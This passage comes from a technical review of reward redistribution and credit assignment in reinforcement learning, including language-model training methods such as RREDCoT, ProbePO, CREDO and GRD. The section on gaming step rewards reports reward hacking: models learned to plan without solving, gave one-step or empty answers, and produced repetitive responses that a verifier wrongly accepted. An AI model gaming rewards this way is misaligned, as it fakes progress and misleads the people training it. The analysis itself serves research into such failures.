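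The correction adds penalties to the loss for the squared gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and for the squared gap between neighbouring scores. Minimising the first penalty makes each intermediate score the expected final score given the text so far, which is the running prediction that RUDDER needs.

| Base model | Complete responses, ordinary | Halfway, ordinary | Complete responses, corrected | Halfway, corrected |
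|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The correction worked well in the larger models but did little for the 1.7B model. In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers had a 10 instead of an 8. The corrected model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the later, correct numbers, while the ordinary model's score was noisy throughout.

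*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an older design with a similar aim, in which the model learns to predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains on both partial and complete responses. None of these changes removes confounding, so even a perfect prediction learned from the two writers above would credit "Certainly" with +0.32.

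Two papers report correlations that appear to contradict Nikulkov's results, but both seem to pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts lead to higher scores than others. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens and its score for the full response. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. If the prompt accounted for 65% of the variation in final scores, a partial score that reflected only the prompt would reach a correlation of 0.81 without distinguishing good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. Some responses in the *InCo-DPO* test also had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. Nikulkov compared responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for credit. *InCo-DPO* also cut the text off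 and scored it as if it were finished, whereas Nikulkov read the scores in the middle of a longer text, as RED does.

### Dividing a verified reward: RREDCoT

If the task has a known answer, the language model can supply the running prediction itself. *RREDCoT* splits the reasoning at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about its next tokens. After each segment, it computes the probability that the model would give the reference answer if it stopped reasoning there, and the probability that it would write the reference solution. A segment's share of the reward is proportional to the change in the sum of these probabilities. The method requires extra evaluations of existing text but doesn't generate any more.

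The second probability can mislead when the model is working towards a valid solution that differs from the reference. The reference then becomes less likely, and a useful segment loses credit. The paper acknowledges that the estimates could be "nonsensical" in such cases, but assumes that they are rare in mathematics.

After 500 training steps with Qwen3 4B, *RREDCoT* beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests. It scored 90.8% against 85.0% on the 2024 AIME competition and 82.3% against 80.4% on MATH500, but scored lower on the 2025 AIME, with 58.3% against 60.0%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain is less than two problems. *RREDCoT* also used reference solutions, which GRPO did not, and needed 1.5 to 2 times the computation. Without a control that assigned each step's share of the reward at random, one cannot tell how much of the gain came from placing credit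 correctly.

### When shares add up but the update is wrong

*RREDCoT* relies on RUDDER's theorem to ensure that redistributing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem applies to an agent that maximises the total reward, whereas *RREDCoT* multiplies each segment's update by that segment's share of the reward.

Suppose half of all responses are right, whatever their opening. The advantage is +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones. A credit model gives a confident opening 80% of the weight in right responses but only 20% in wrong ones, with the remainder going to the rest of the response. The opening's average credit is

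$$\tfrac12(0.8) - \tfrac12(0.2) = +0.3.$$

A plain opening that always gets half of the weight receives an average credit of 0. Training would therefore favour the confident opening, even though the shares add up to 1 in every response and the opening has no effect.

Normalisation adds a second difficulty. In the main experiment, *RREDCoT* divides the shares by the sum of their absolute values, so changes of +0.6, −0.2 and +0.4 become 0.50, −0.17 and 0.33, which add up to 0.67 instead of 1. A second version makes all shares positive and keeps the sum at 1, but in a successful response it gives some positive credit even to a segment that made the right answer less likely.

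### Sampling what would have happened next

Hu and colleagues' method, ProbePO, needs neither a reward model for partial responses nor a reference solution. It cuts a response off at selected points and has the current model finish it several times from each one. The share of successful continuations estimates the chance of success from that point. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate between its start and its end. A segment that only restates the question would leave the true chance unchanged, so its credit would be zero apart from sampling error.

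That error is considerable. If the chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has one of 0.25. A segment without any effect could easily get a credit of that size. ProbePO therefore pulls each estimate towards $\mu$, the average reward of the group:

$$\hat V = \frac{M\,\hat V_{\text{raw}} + n_0\,\mu}{M + n_0}.$$

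With $M = 8$ continuations and $n_0 = 4$, the settings in the paper's examples, this reduces the error in the difference to 0.17. ProbePO then shifts the credits so that they average zero over the response's tokens, and adds them to the GRPO advantage. The average advantage per token stays the same, but as with *RREDCoT*, the average update may still change.

In one of those examples, the model correctly derived the answer 10 to a geometry problem, then reused a wrong ratio and answered 5. The reversal got the strongest penalty, and the earlier derivation got a milder one than under GRPO.

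Across six mathematics benchmarks, ProbePO's average score was 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points above GRPO's, depending on the base model. Two controls on a 4B model used the same number of continuations. Measuring at random points lowered the average from 41.4% to 40.1%, and so did leaving out the pull towards $\mu$. These controls show that it matters where the measurements are taken and how precise they are. Shuffling the measured credits among the segments would have tested more directly whether the gain came from correct credit or merely from uneven credit, but neither control did this.

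Sampling more continuations did not by itself improve results. VinePPO, an earlier method that samples continuations at every reasoning step, used 10.7 times as many extra continuations per update as ProbePO but averaged 17.3% on a 7B model, compared with ProbePO's 19.3%.

### CREDO and its controls

Leng, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran more informative controls in *CREDO*. Their agent answers questions about dated events by searching a database, selecting facts and reasoning from them. If the selected facts contain words from the correct answer, CREDO takes a share of every token's weight in the GRPO update, 4% by default, and divides it among the tokens of the final reasoning and answer. In a 100-token response where the final reasoning and answer take up 20 tokens, each of those 20 gets a weight of 1.16 and each of the other 80 gets 0.96. CREDO also gives separate "local" credit to searches,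 selections and answers that were better than those in other attempts at the same question. This lets the agent learn even from a group of attempts that all failed, which made up 31% of groups in the first stage of training.

| Training method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 385 (77.0%) |
| Local credit, no redistribution | 401 (80.2%) |
| Local credit, weight moved to random tokens | 395 (79.0%) |
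| Local credit, weight moved without checking the facts | 392 (78.4%) |
| CREDO | 412 (82.4%) |

Both controls with misplaced weight did worse than no redistribution, which suggests that the placement matters, but the differences are small. The 95% interval for CREDO's gain over local credit alone runs from −0.8 to +5.2 percentage points, and it accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. The gain over GRPO is more secure, with an interval from 2.2 to 8.8 points, but most of it came from the local credit.

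The check on the facts can itself give spurious credit, because it only matches words. An agent can earn local credit for finding a fact that names the right person but gives the wrong year. When Leng and colleagues changed the time or the relation in the facts for 40 questions but kept the answer's words, the word overlap stayed positive in all 40.

A later test of the trained models suggests the same weakness but doesn't prove it. On harder questions that came with all the necessary facts, adding four facts from the wrong time lowered CREDO's accuracy from 69% to 56%, and lowered the accuracy of the version without redistribution from 63% to 54%. On simpler questions, such facts barely affected CREDO's accuracy.

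### When explanations decide who gets credit

Corcoll and colleagues credit the events that a language model cites, a method they call "explanatory world models". Besides the two games described earlier, they tested it on simulated film recommendations. Each session had 30 recommendations, and Claude divided the session's total reward among them. Claude received a profile of the user and details of the films, but not the individual rewards.

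The agent trained on Claude's division of the reward did better in evaluation than one trained on the actual reward for each film. This is surprising, because a film's simulated reward did not depend on the films before it, so the actual rewards were already the correct credit. The agent probably did better because training and evaluation used different simulators of viewers' tastes. In an example session, Claude's division agreed fairly well with the evaluation simulator where the two simulators disagreed. Claude's knowledge of films had thus added information that the training reward lacked. The result shows that such knowledge can be useful, but not that the credit was faithful to the reward.

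Hiding the film names from Claude made the agent perform worse. In a similar test with short videos, where the prompt contained mostly anonymous identifiers, the method did worse than training on the actual rewards. Explanations of this kind therefore depend heavily on the model recognising what it is explaining.

### Gaming a sum of step rewards

The clearest case of exploitation involves process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on whether each reasoning step was correct, and used its scores as rewards for a language model. The usual rule values a step at the sum of its own reward and all later ones.

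The table shows one of their training examples. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the first error is in step 5.

| Step | Step reward | Sum from this step on | Same, with the minimum-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
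| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the rewards strongly reinforces planning steps and discourages attempts to solve the problem. The model learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed soon after it began.

Cheng and colleagues propose that a response should be worth only as much as its worst step. In practice, they multiply each step reward $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

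$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

As the setting $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the worst step. The table uses $T = 1$, which is enough to make every sum negative and to give the first wrong step the lowest value. With this rule, training on step rewards did about as well as training on verified answers and took 30% as many training steps. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the training produced the paper's best model, which averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

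The minimum removes the incentive to add easy steps, because an extra step can never raise it. However, leaving out a risky step can raise the minimum. If the response in the table had stopped after its first planning step, its minimum would have been 0.97. Cheng and colleagues found models exploiting the step rewards with responses of one step or none, and they changed the baseline to counter this. Verifying answers also helps, because a response without an answer fails the check. But long, repetitive responses that the verifier wrongly accepted still made training collapse within five updates.

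### Step labels and outcomes

This collapse is not direct evidence about reward redistribution, because the step rewards came from human labels and nothing tied their sum to the final result. If the credits had to add up to the true return, a response that only planned would have earned 0 in total. The lesson still applies to credit models that learn from outcomes but let the total credit grow with the number of steps. In those models, a response could repeat an easy planning step for more credit, as the agent could by ringing the bell three times.

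Step labels and scores learned from outcomes also measure different things. A step that correctly restates the question should be labelled correct, but it should get no credit for the outcome because it does not change the chance of success. Success with step labels therefore does not show that scores learned from outcomes can locate errors. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, a 72B model trained on step labels scored 78.3, while Nikulkov's 8B model, trained only on final answers, scored 44.9. The difference in size probably explains part of the gap.

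### Changing a step to check its credit

The most direct way to check a step's credit is to change the step and see whether the outcome changes. *InT* (2026) has the language model compare its own failed reasoning with a human-written solution, identify the step where it went wrong, and propose a replacement. The model can often do this for problems it cannot solve, because comparing is easier than solving. One can then test the model's choice by sampling continuations from the old step and from the new one. If the model picked the wrong step, the success rates should hardly differ.

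The choice of outcome matters in such tests because a segment can strongly affect what the model writes next without making the answer any more likely to be right. *RREDCoT* includes an experiment with leave-one-out attribution, which measures how much the model's predictions change when part of the text is removed. Its scores closely followed a gradient-based measure of influence on the text, while *RREDCoT*'s credit was closest to estimates from sampled continuations.

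In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the step the same and change the situation. In one scenario, Maya asks a colleague, Leo, for help with a presentation. In the first version she can attend and wants him only to review her slides. In the second she cannot attend and needs him to present. If Leo immediately says "I'll take over", he sounds helpful in both versions, but the offer is right only in the second. Judging by tone is risky because, across 13 language models, 36% of the conversations that a language-model judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving their goal failed a check of the resulting plan.

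PaCPO, a training method, has the agent propose a tentative plan after each turn and checks the plan in both versions. Once Maya's situation is known, a turn gets extra credit if the plan formed in each version fits that version and not the other. The final turn gets the reward minus the credit already given, so the total stays the same. A lucky offer to take over earns no extra credit, because the plans in the two versions are identical. But it still earns some ordinary credit in the version where it fits, and the ordinary credit is larger than the extra credit, at 0.25 compared with 0.10.

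PaCPO raised the number of tasks an 8B model completed from 49 to 68 out of 240. With the same number of training conversations, GRPO reached 63 and PPO reached 60, so checking credit in both versions added at most a few percentage points.

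## Do methods that learn causal structure credit only causes?

Most of the credit models so far receive every feature of the state and learn how much each one counts. Some newer methods first try to infer which features affect the reward, then withhold the others from the credit model. Statisticians call the first step causal discovery, which means inferring from data which variables influence which. If it worked perfectly, the bell in the running example would get no credit, because the model would never receive it. In practice, the methods select features by how well they predict the return or by whether the agent can change them, but neither criterion establishes that a feature causes the return.

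### Generative Return Decomposition

Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), introduced the best-known method of this kind, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD). It treats the state as a list of separate numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and the action as another list. It assumes that the environment produces a hidden reward $r_t$ at every step and that the return is the sum of these rewards. Binary masks, which are lists of zeros and ones, mark the inputs that affect the reward:

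$$r_t = g\big(C^{s\to r} \odot s_t,\; C^{a\to r} \odot a_t,\; \epsilon_t\big), \qquad G = \sum_t r_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes that input. The function $g$ is unknown, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. Two other masks show which parts of the state and action affect each entry of the next state.

Training minimises the sum of three terms. The first is the squared gap between the return and the sum of the predicted rewards, as in other methods that fit per-step rewards to a total. The second is a separate network's error in predicting the next state from its masked inputs, which trains the masks between states. The third is a sparsity penalty that pushes every mask entry towards zero. Gradient descent cannot switch an entry between zero and one, so GRD learns a probability for each entry and samples masks from these probabilities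 during training. When it computes rewards for the agent, it keeps the entries with a probability of at least one half.

The masks also limit the policy's input to the state entries that affect the reward directly or through later states. Zhang and colleagues call this reduced state the compact representation.

GRD should work well in the version of the running example where the bell rings in 90% of key episodes and 10% of the others. Once the model uses the key, the bell no longer improves its predictions, so even a light penalty removes the bell from the model's inputs.

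### Why a sparse predictor need not be a cause

The sparsity penalty helps much less if the bell and the key always occur together. A model can then predict every return from either one alone, and the penalty is the same whichever it uses. The penalty does rule out the equal split, which needs both inputs. As shown earlier, the equal split is harmless unless ringing the bell reduces the return, whereas crediting only the bell leaves the agent no reason to take the key. The penalty therefore replaces a moderate error with either no error or a severe one.

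The compact representation can make the severe error worse. If the mask keeps the bell and drops the key, and no other retained entry depends on the key, the policy's input no longer shows whether the agent holds the key.

A hidden cause leads to a different failure, in which a sparsity penalty removes a real cause before a spurious one. In the earlier case where the credit model does not receive the key, the bell's spurious coefficient of 8 reduces the average squared error from 25 to 9. If the agent also wipes its feet on entering in a random half of its episodes, and this adds 1 to the return, using that input reduces the error by only 0.25. Because a penalty per input removes weak predictors whether or not they are causes, it would remove foot-wiping at a much lower strength than it would need to remove the bell.

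A model can assign spurious credit even with a correct mask, because the mask determines which variables the model can use but not how it uses them. In the feeding experiment of Tien and colleagues, the robot learned to move the spoon in the wrong way, although the spoon's position mattered to the task. A mask could have prevented this only by removing a feature that the model needed.

### What the identifiability proof assumes

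Zhang and colleagues claim that the masks, the hidden rewards and the reward function are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. The claim depends on the learner observing the full state, the action and the return, and on there being no unobserved confounders. It also assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that variables do not affect each other within a single step, and that the noise is independent.

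Two more assumptions connect the causal graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, variables that the graph separates are statistically independent. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from separation in the graph rather than from coincidence.

These assumptions exclude the two difficult cases above. If the bell and the key always occur together, the key gives no further information about the return once the bell is known. The key then looks irrelevant in the data even though it is the cause, which violates faithfulness. If the key is missing from the model's input, it is an unobserved confounder. GRD's theory therefore does not guarantee that the method will avoid spurious credit in either case.

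The proof also has a gap, because the returns alone do not determine the hidden rewards. The proof models the reward as a weighted sum of features, adds the features up over each episode, and estimates the weights by regularised least squares. As shown earlier, the penalty guarantees that the estimate is unique, but not that it is correct. In the running example, crediting the key and crediting the door fit every return equally well, so the estimate splits the 10 between them, although the environment gives all of it at the door.

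The proof relies on tests of whether variables are independent to justify the masks. Testing the links from the state to the reward would require the per-step rewards, which the learner never observes. Zhang and colleagues list confounders as a limitation and leave partially observed tasks to future work.

### Results on robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight MuJoCo tasks, running each method five times and giving the whole reward at the end of each episode. GRD scored higher than IRCR and both versions of RRD on all eight. It reached about 15,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best rival, and 6,500 on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 6,000. On three robot-arm tasks, it matched or outperformed RRD.

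Some of this gain comes from giving the policy a compact representation of the state, which makes learning easier even if the credit stays the same. When the policy received the full state instead, GRD scored lower on every MuJoCo task.

The most direct test of the masks used Swimmer, a snake-like robot. Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty on links from the state to the reward and recorded the agent's score and the share of state entries the mask kept.

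| Penalty | Score at 500,000 steps | Entries kept | Score at 1 million steps | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 ± 55 | 80% | 159 ± 25 | 78% |
| 0.000003 | 217 ± 100 | 68% | 220 ± 102 | 50% |
| 0.000005 | 286 ± 77 | 77% | 262 ± 94 | 66% |
| 0.00005 | 141 ± 96 | 25% | 158 ± 90 | 17% |

At one million steps, the score rises from 159 without a penalty to 262 with a moderate one, then falls to 158 when the penalty is ten times stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak penalty leaves redundant entries in the model, while a strong one removes entries that the reward depends on. The second part is plausible because the strongest penalty left only a sixth of the entries.

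The first half fits the numbers less well. At 500,000 steps, the masks without a penalty and those with the best penalty kept almost the same share of entries, 80% and 77%, but the scores were 131 and 286. The penalty may have led the masks to keep better entries, or it may have helped training in some other way. The scores also vary widely between runs. If each setting had five runs, as in the main experiment, the gap between 159 and 262 is a little over twice its standard error.

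Someone using GRD on a new task must choose the penalty without knowing the true causes. Zhang and colleagues set it separately for each task, and the penalty on state-to-reward links differs by a factor of 100 between tasks. Choosing the setting that gives the highest true return does not guarantee a causally correct mask.

There is some direct evidence that the credit was accurate. On Ant, the learned rewards closely followed the true per-step rewards that the researchers had withheld. The mask also linked all eight parts of the action to the reward, which is correct because the task penalises large actions. On Swimmer, the plotted mask linked every state entry to the reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that any movement of the robot can affect its position, but the mask would look the same if the method had failed to exclude anything.

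### A noise test of the policy

Zhang and colleagues also tested how noise affects trained agents in the Ant task, which may look like a test for spurious credit. The simulator does not use 84 of the state's 111 entries, and the researchers added random noise to those entries during evaluation. GRD's performance did not change, while the other methods performed worse.

However, the noise was added to the policy's inputs after training, when the credit model was no longer in use. GRD's policy does not receive the unused entries, so noise in them cannot affect it. A policy trained on RRD's rewards would have been just as robust to this noise if the same entries had been removed from its inputs. Unused entries also have no reason to be correlated with the reward, so they are more like a broken bell than one that rings whenever the agent takes the key.

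A direct test, as described earlier, would intervene on a distractor that accompanies the reward. None of the eight tasks contains a planted one.

### Correcting for a hidden confounder

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model of someone else's recorded behaviour in which a hidden factor can affect the action, the reward and the next state at the same time. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three ways to correct for such a factor, each of which needs information beyond the bell and the return.

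The simplest is back-door adjustment, which requires a record of the confounder. In the running example, one compares episodes with and without the bell separately for each value of the key $K$, then averages over how common each value is:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid do(B=b)] = \sum_{k} P(K=k)\;\mathbb{E}[G \mid B=b, K=k] = \tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5.$$

The result is 5 whether or not the bell rings, so the bell has no effect.

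Front-door adjustment can work without data on the confounder. It requires that the action affect the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable, and that the confounder not directly influence that variable.

The last option is a proxy, a recorded variable correlated with the hidden factor. Suppose the records omit the key but include a metal detector that is right 80% of the time about whether the agent holds it, regardless of the bell. Treating the detector's reading as the key itself lowers the bell's apparent effect only from 8 to about 6.7, when the true effect is 0. Proxy methods must therefore account for the proxy's errors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) derives an expression for a confounded reward in terms of observable variables in partially observed tasks, but the derivation needs further assumptions about how the proxies relate to the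 hidden state.

GRD includes none of these corrections. Its masks can only choose among the variables that the model receives.

### Dividing credit among agents

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the same idea to teams. Their method, CAST, first divides the return into a team reward for each step and then divides each team reward among the agents. Every agent $n$ has its own mask $C^n$, which marks the parts of the state that affect its individual reward:

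$$r^n_t = f^n\big(C^n \odot s_t,\; a^n_t,\; \epsilon^n_t\big), \qquad R_t = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g^n\big(r^1_t, \dots, r^N_t\big).$$

Earlier methods usually assume that the team reward $R_t$ is the sum of the individual rewards. The functions $g^n$ allow more complicated combinations. For example, a medic in a team game may be essential to the attackers' success without scoring anything alone. CAST requires the combination to be invertible, so that different sets of individual rewards give different sets of transformed rewards.

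According to the theory, this condition, together with the Markov condition and faithfulness, makes the masks identifiable. Invertibility alone is not enough, because the environment provides only one total reward, summed over all agents and steps. A total of 10 could be 10 for the attacker and 0 for the medic, or 5 each. The data can distinguish these splits only if they include situations in which the two agents behave differently. If the medic heals exactly when the attacker attacks, their contributions are as hard to separate as those of the bell and the key.

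The individual rewards are identifiable only up to an invertible transformation, so the method might recover their logarithms instead, or even a version that falls when the true reward rises. Zhang and colleagues argue that an increasing transformation is harmless because it leads to the same best policy. This holds for a single choice between guaranteed rewards, but not for totals over several steps. Suppose one policy earns 9 and then 0, while another earns 4 twice. The first policy is better, with a total of 9 against 8. If the method recovers the square roots of the rewards, the totals become 3 and 4, so the second policy looks better.

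Correct individual rewards can also lead agents to act against the team's interests. Each agent in CAST learns from its own reward, so the footballer in the earlier example could still earn more by shooting when passing would be better for the team.

The extended abstract reports that CAST achieved the best results so far on a set of simple multi-agent games, but gives no scores. CAST used the agents' observations in these experiments because the full state was not available during training. If those observations omit something that influences both the recorded features and the team's reward, it can again act as a hidden confounder.

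### Testing what an action changes

GRD and CAST learn their masks from whatever episodes the agents happen to produce. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, selects features by whether the agent's actions change them. The method, VCBM, is for small tasks with two actions and a fully observed state. For each part of the state, it counts how often that part changes after each action. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the two rates, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of steps, and $\hat p$ is the overall rate of change, the test statistic is

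$$z = \frac{|\rho_0 - \rho_1|}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)}}.$$

VCBM labels a part "controlled" if $z$ is above 4. It labels a part a "clock" if the part changes on over 90% of steps after either action, "static" if it never changes, and "noise" otherwise.

A situation becomes a "bookmark" if it matches one that came just before a controlled part changed. At each bookmark, VCBM tries both actions at random until it has tried each 60 times, and records each action's average whole-episode return. It then increasingly chooses the action with the higher average. At all other steps it acts at random. It ignores the noise parts when grouping episodes.

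The test shows whether an action changes something, but not whether the change affects the return. Suppose the bell's entry in the state changes on 100 of 1,000 steps with one action and on none of 1,000 steps with the other. Then $z$ is about 10, and VCBM labels the bell as controlled even if the bell has no effect on the return.

The random trials prevent this mistake from turning into spurious credit. Once the agent holds the key, its average return is 10 whether it rings the bell or not, so the trials give no basis for preferring to ring it. A hidden confounder cannot bias these trials either, because it cannot influence a random choice. The useless bell still increases the number of trials needed, since VCBM keeps separate averages for each combination of controlled parts. Five useless switches could create 32 times as many situations, and each would need its own 120 trials.

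The test can also miss real causes. If one action always turns a dial up and the other always turns it down, the dial changes at every step whichever action is taken, so VCBM would label it a clock. If an action affects the return without visibly changing the state, VCBM would not detect the effect and would keep acting at random at that step. Selvakumar's claim that steps outside the bookmarks cannot affect the outcome once the labels have settled is therefore true only if the test has found every relevant change.

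### Repairing watches

Selvakumar compared VCBM with RUDDER on a simulated repair shop. At the start of each episode, the agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to pay for a repair. Its actions in the next 50 steps have no effect, but two random counters record transport problems. At the end, a repaired watch sells for a price that depends on the brand, minus the transport costs. On average, a repair gains 3.5 for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. One of the counters alone makes the proceeds vary by about 11, so luck largely hides the effect of the decision.

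Over 20 runs per method, VCBM needed an average of 1,532 episodes before 95% of its recent decisions were right, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference. One VCBM run took 7,757 episodes, while the other 19 all took between 1,196 and 1,221. Much of this regularity comes from VCBM's fixed schedule of about 40 episodes of observation, followed by the 480 trials it needs to test both actions for all four brands. The success measure is an average across 750 episodes.

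VCBM also labelled all five parts of the state correctly in every run. Only one part, which records whether the agent has repaired the watch, responds to the agent's action, and that part affects the return too. The task has no distractor that the agent can control, so it can't test whether VCBM tells such a distractor from a cause. Parts labelled "noise" can still be relevant, since the two transport counters help determine the return.

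The experiment also does not show how much the causal test contributed. Selvakumar does not include a control agent that tries both repair decisions equally often for each brand and averages the results, without testing the parts of the state. Such an agent might have learned just as fast.

### A hand-written rule for AppWorld

Selvakumar considers this kind of causal discovery impractical for language models, because the state is free text rather than a short list of parts. The second version of VCBM replaces the test with a rule. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps where an agent completes tasks by calling tools, VCBM bookmarks every turn in which the agent changes something in an app. It gives the most weight to the bookmarked turns whose output shares the most words with the episode's final output.

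This rule bookmarks turns that change something, whether or not they are causes or reliable predictors. It therefore counts a pointless message but misses a lookup of the password that makes the task possible, because looking something up changes nothing. VCBM does not run random trials here that would correct such errors.

Corcoll and colleagues instead use a language model to select the events. One of their prompts tells the model to check whether removing an event would make the outcome less expected. The model only predicts the effect of the removal. Li and colleagues replay the episode without the event to compute Shapley credit, but Corcoll and colleagues do not, so the events their model selects are plausible but untested causes.

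Selvakumar trained one 7-billion-parameter model with VCBM and another with LOOP, a method that gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. At the last training step, the VCBM model succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (45.8%) and the LOOP model in 17 of 48 (35.4%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

The two final batches of tasks also differed in difficulty. The VCBM model solved half of the easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its overall rate of 45.8% therefore implies that about 8% of its tasks were hard, compared with about 17% of LOOP's. With LOOP's mix of tasks, the same success rates would give VCBM 41.7%. Selvakumar presents the single run per method as a demonstration, not as confirmation.

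### Removing what would have happened anyway

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) bases its credit model on a causal graph drawn by experts rather than one learned from data. The system will decide when a phone app suggests physical activity to people in cardiac rehabilitation. It will make 12 decisions a week, and the reward is a single weekly score for how participants feel about exercise.

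One sign that a suggestion worked is the number of steps a participant takes in the next four hours. But people also walk without any suggestion. If someone usually walks 3,000 steps on Saturday morning and 1,000 on Tuesday morning, and a suggestion adds 200 on either day, the raw counts make the Saturday suggestion look much more effective. Liu and colleagues therefore fit a regression that separates the two:

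$$\text{steps}_t = \underbrace{b(s_t)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{A_t\,(\beta_0 + \beta_1 h_t)}_{\text{effect of the suggestion}} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and $h_t$ is 0 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon. (The actual model uses the logarithm of the step count.) The credit model receives only the estimated effect of the suggestion. In a second stage, it fits a reward for each of the 12 decisions so that the 12 rewards add up to the weekly reward.

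This also protects against some unrecorded confounders. Suppose a sunny week adds 2,000 steps and raises the weekly score by 1, while a suggestion adds 200 steps but does not affect the score. A credit model fitted to raw steps would assign 1 point to every 2,000 steps, and so a spurious credit of 0.1 to each suggestion. The weather does not bias the estimated effect of a suggestion if the app sends suggestions at random, because sunny and rainy weeks then contain equally many on average. The credit for a suggestion therefore tends towards zero as the data grow.

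Randomisation is essential to this argument. In the first week, the app sends suggestions with a probability of 50%. Later, it sets the probability itself but keeps it between 10% and 90%. Its choices then depend only on recorded information, which the credit model can take into account.

The protection does not cover one of the credit model's inputs, the number of times participants open the app, which is not corrected for a baseline. Engaged participants may both open the app more often and enjoy exercise more, so this input could receive spurious credit. Liu and colleagues leave it uncorrected because suggestions appear to have little effect on it. A small effect would also limit how much credit a suggestion could gain through this input.

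Liu and colleagues tested the system in a simulator based on 28 participants in an earlier trial. They ran 200 simulated trials, each following 75 people for 36 weeks. Neither the standard learning algorithm nor a version with potential-based shaping did better than sending suggestions at random. Only the version that added reward redistribution to the shaping did better. Its advantage was small when suggestions had weak or moderate effects and clear when the effects were strong. They did not test redistribution without the baseline correction, so the results do not show how much that correction helped.

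The simulator uses the same expert graph as the credit model, so it could not reveal a mistake in the graph. Liu and colleagues created the environment with strong effects by amplifying the effect of suggestions on steps and mood, and of steps on the weekly score. The credit model uses these same pathways, so the clearest result came from the environment most favourable to the method.

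## Can invariance across policies or environments remove spurious credit?

Methods that learn causal masks fit them to a single pool of episodes. Another approach separates episodes by source and compares them. The key determines the return under any policy, but the bell predicts the return only while the agent rings it mostly after taking the key. A credit model restricted to relationships that hold in every source should therefore credit the key and not the bell.

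### The same fit under two policies

The first policy rings the bell in 90% of the episodes where it takes the key and in 10% of the others. A second policy takes the key just as often but rings the bell at random. The table gives the best prediction of the return under each policy and for an equal mixture of their episodes.

| Model's input | First policy | Second policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
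| Bell only | $1 + 8B$ | $5$ | $3 + 4B$ |
| Key only | $10K$ | $10K$ | $10K$ |
| Key and bell | $10K$ | $10K$ | $10K$ |
| Nothing | $5$ | $5$ | $5$ |

When the bell is the only input, its coefficient falls from 8 to 0, while the key's coefficient stays at 10. Mixing the episodes hides this change and gives the bell a coefficient of 4.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a method. The method tests every set of inputs and keeps those whose predictions hold equally well in all settings. Under the method's assumptions, the set of true causes is very likely to be among those it keeps. It then identifies as causes only the inputs that appear in every set it keeps.

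In the example, three sets pass the test: the key alone, the key with the bell, and the empty set. The empty set passes because both policies have an average return of 5. No input is in all three sets, so the method identifies no cause. If the second policy took the key 80% of the time, its average return would be 8, the empty set would no longer pass, and the method would correctly identify the key. This caution protects against false causes, but the method often misses real ones. The number of sets also doubles with every added input, so the method can't be used on images.

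### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over sets with a training objective for neural networks, known as IRM. A network $\Phi$ turns the inputs into features, and a simple final layer $w$ makes the prediction. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

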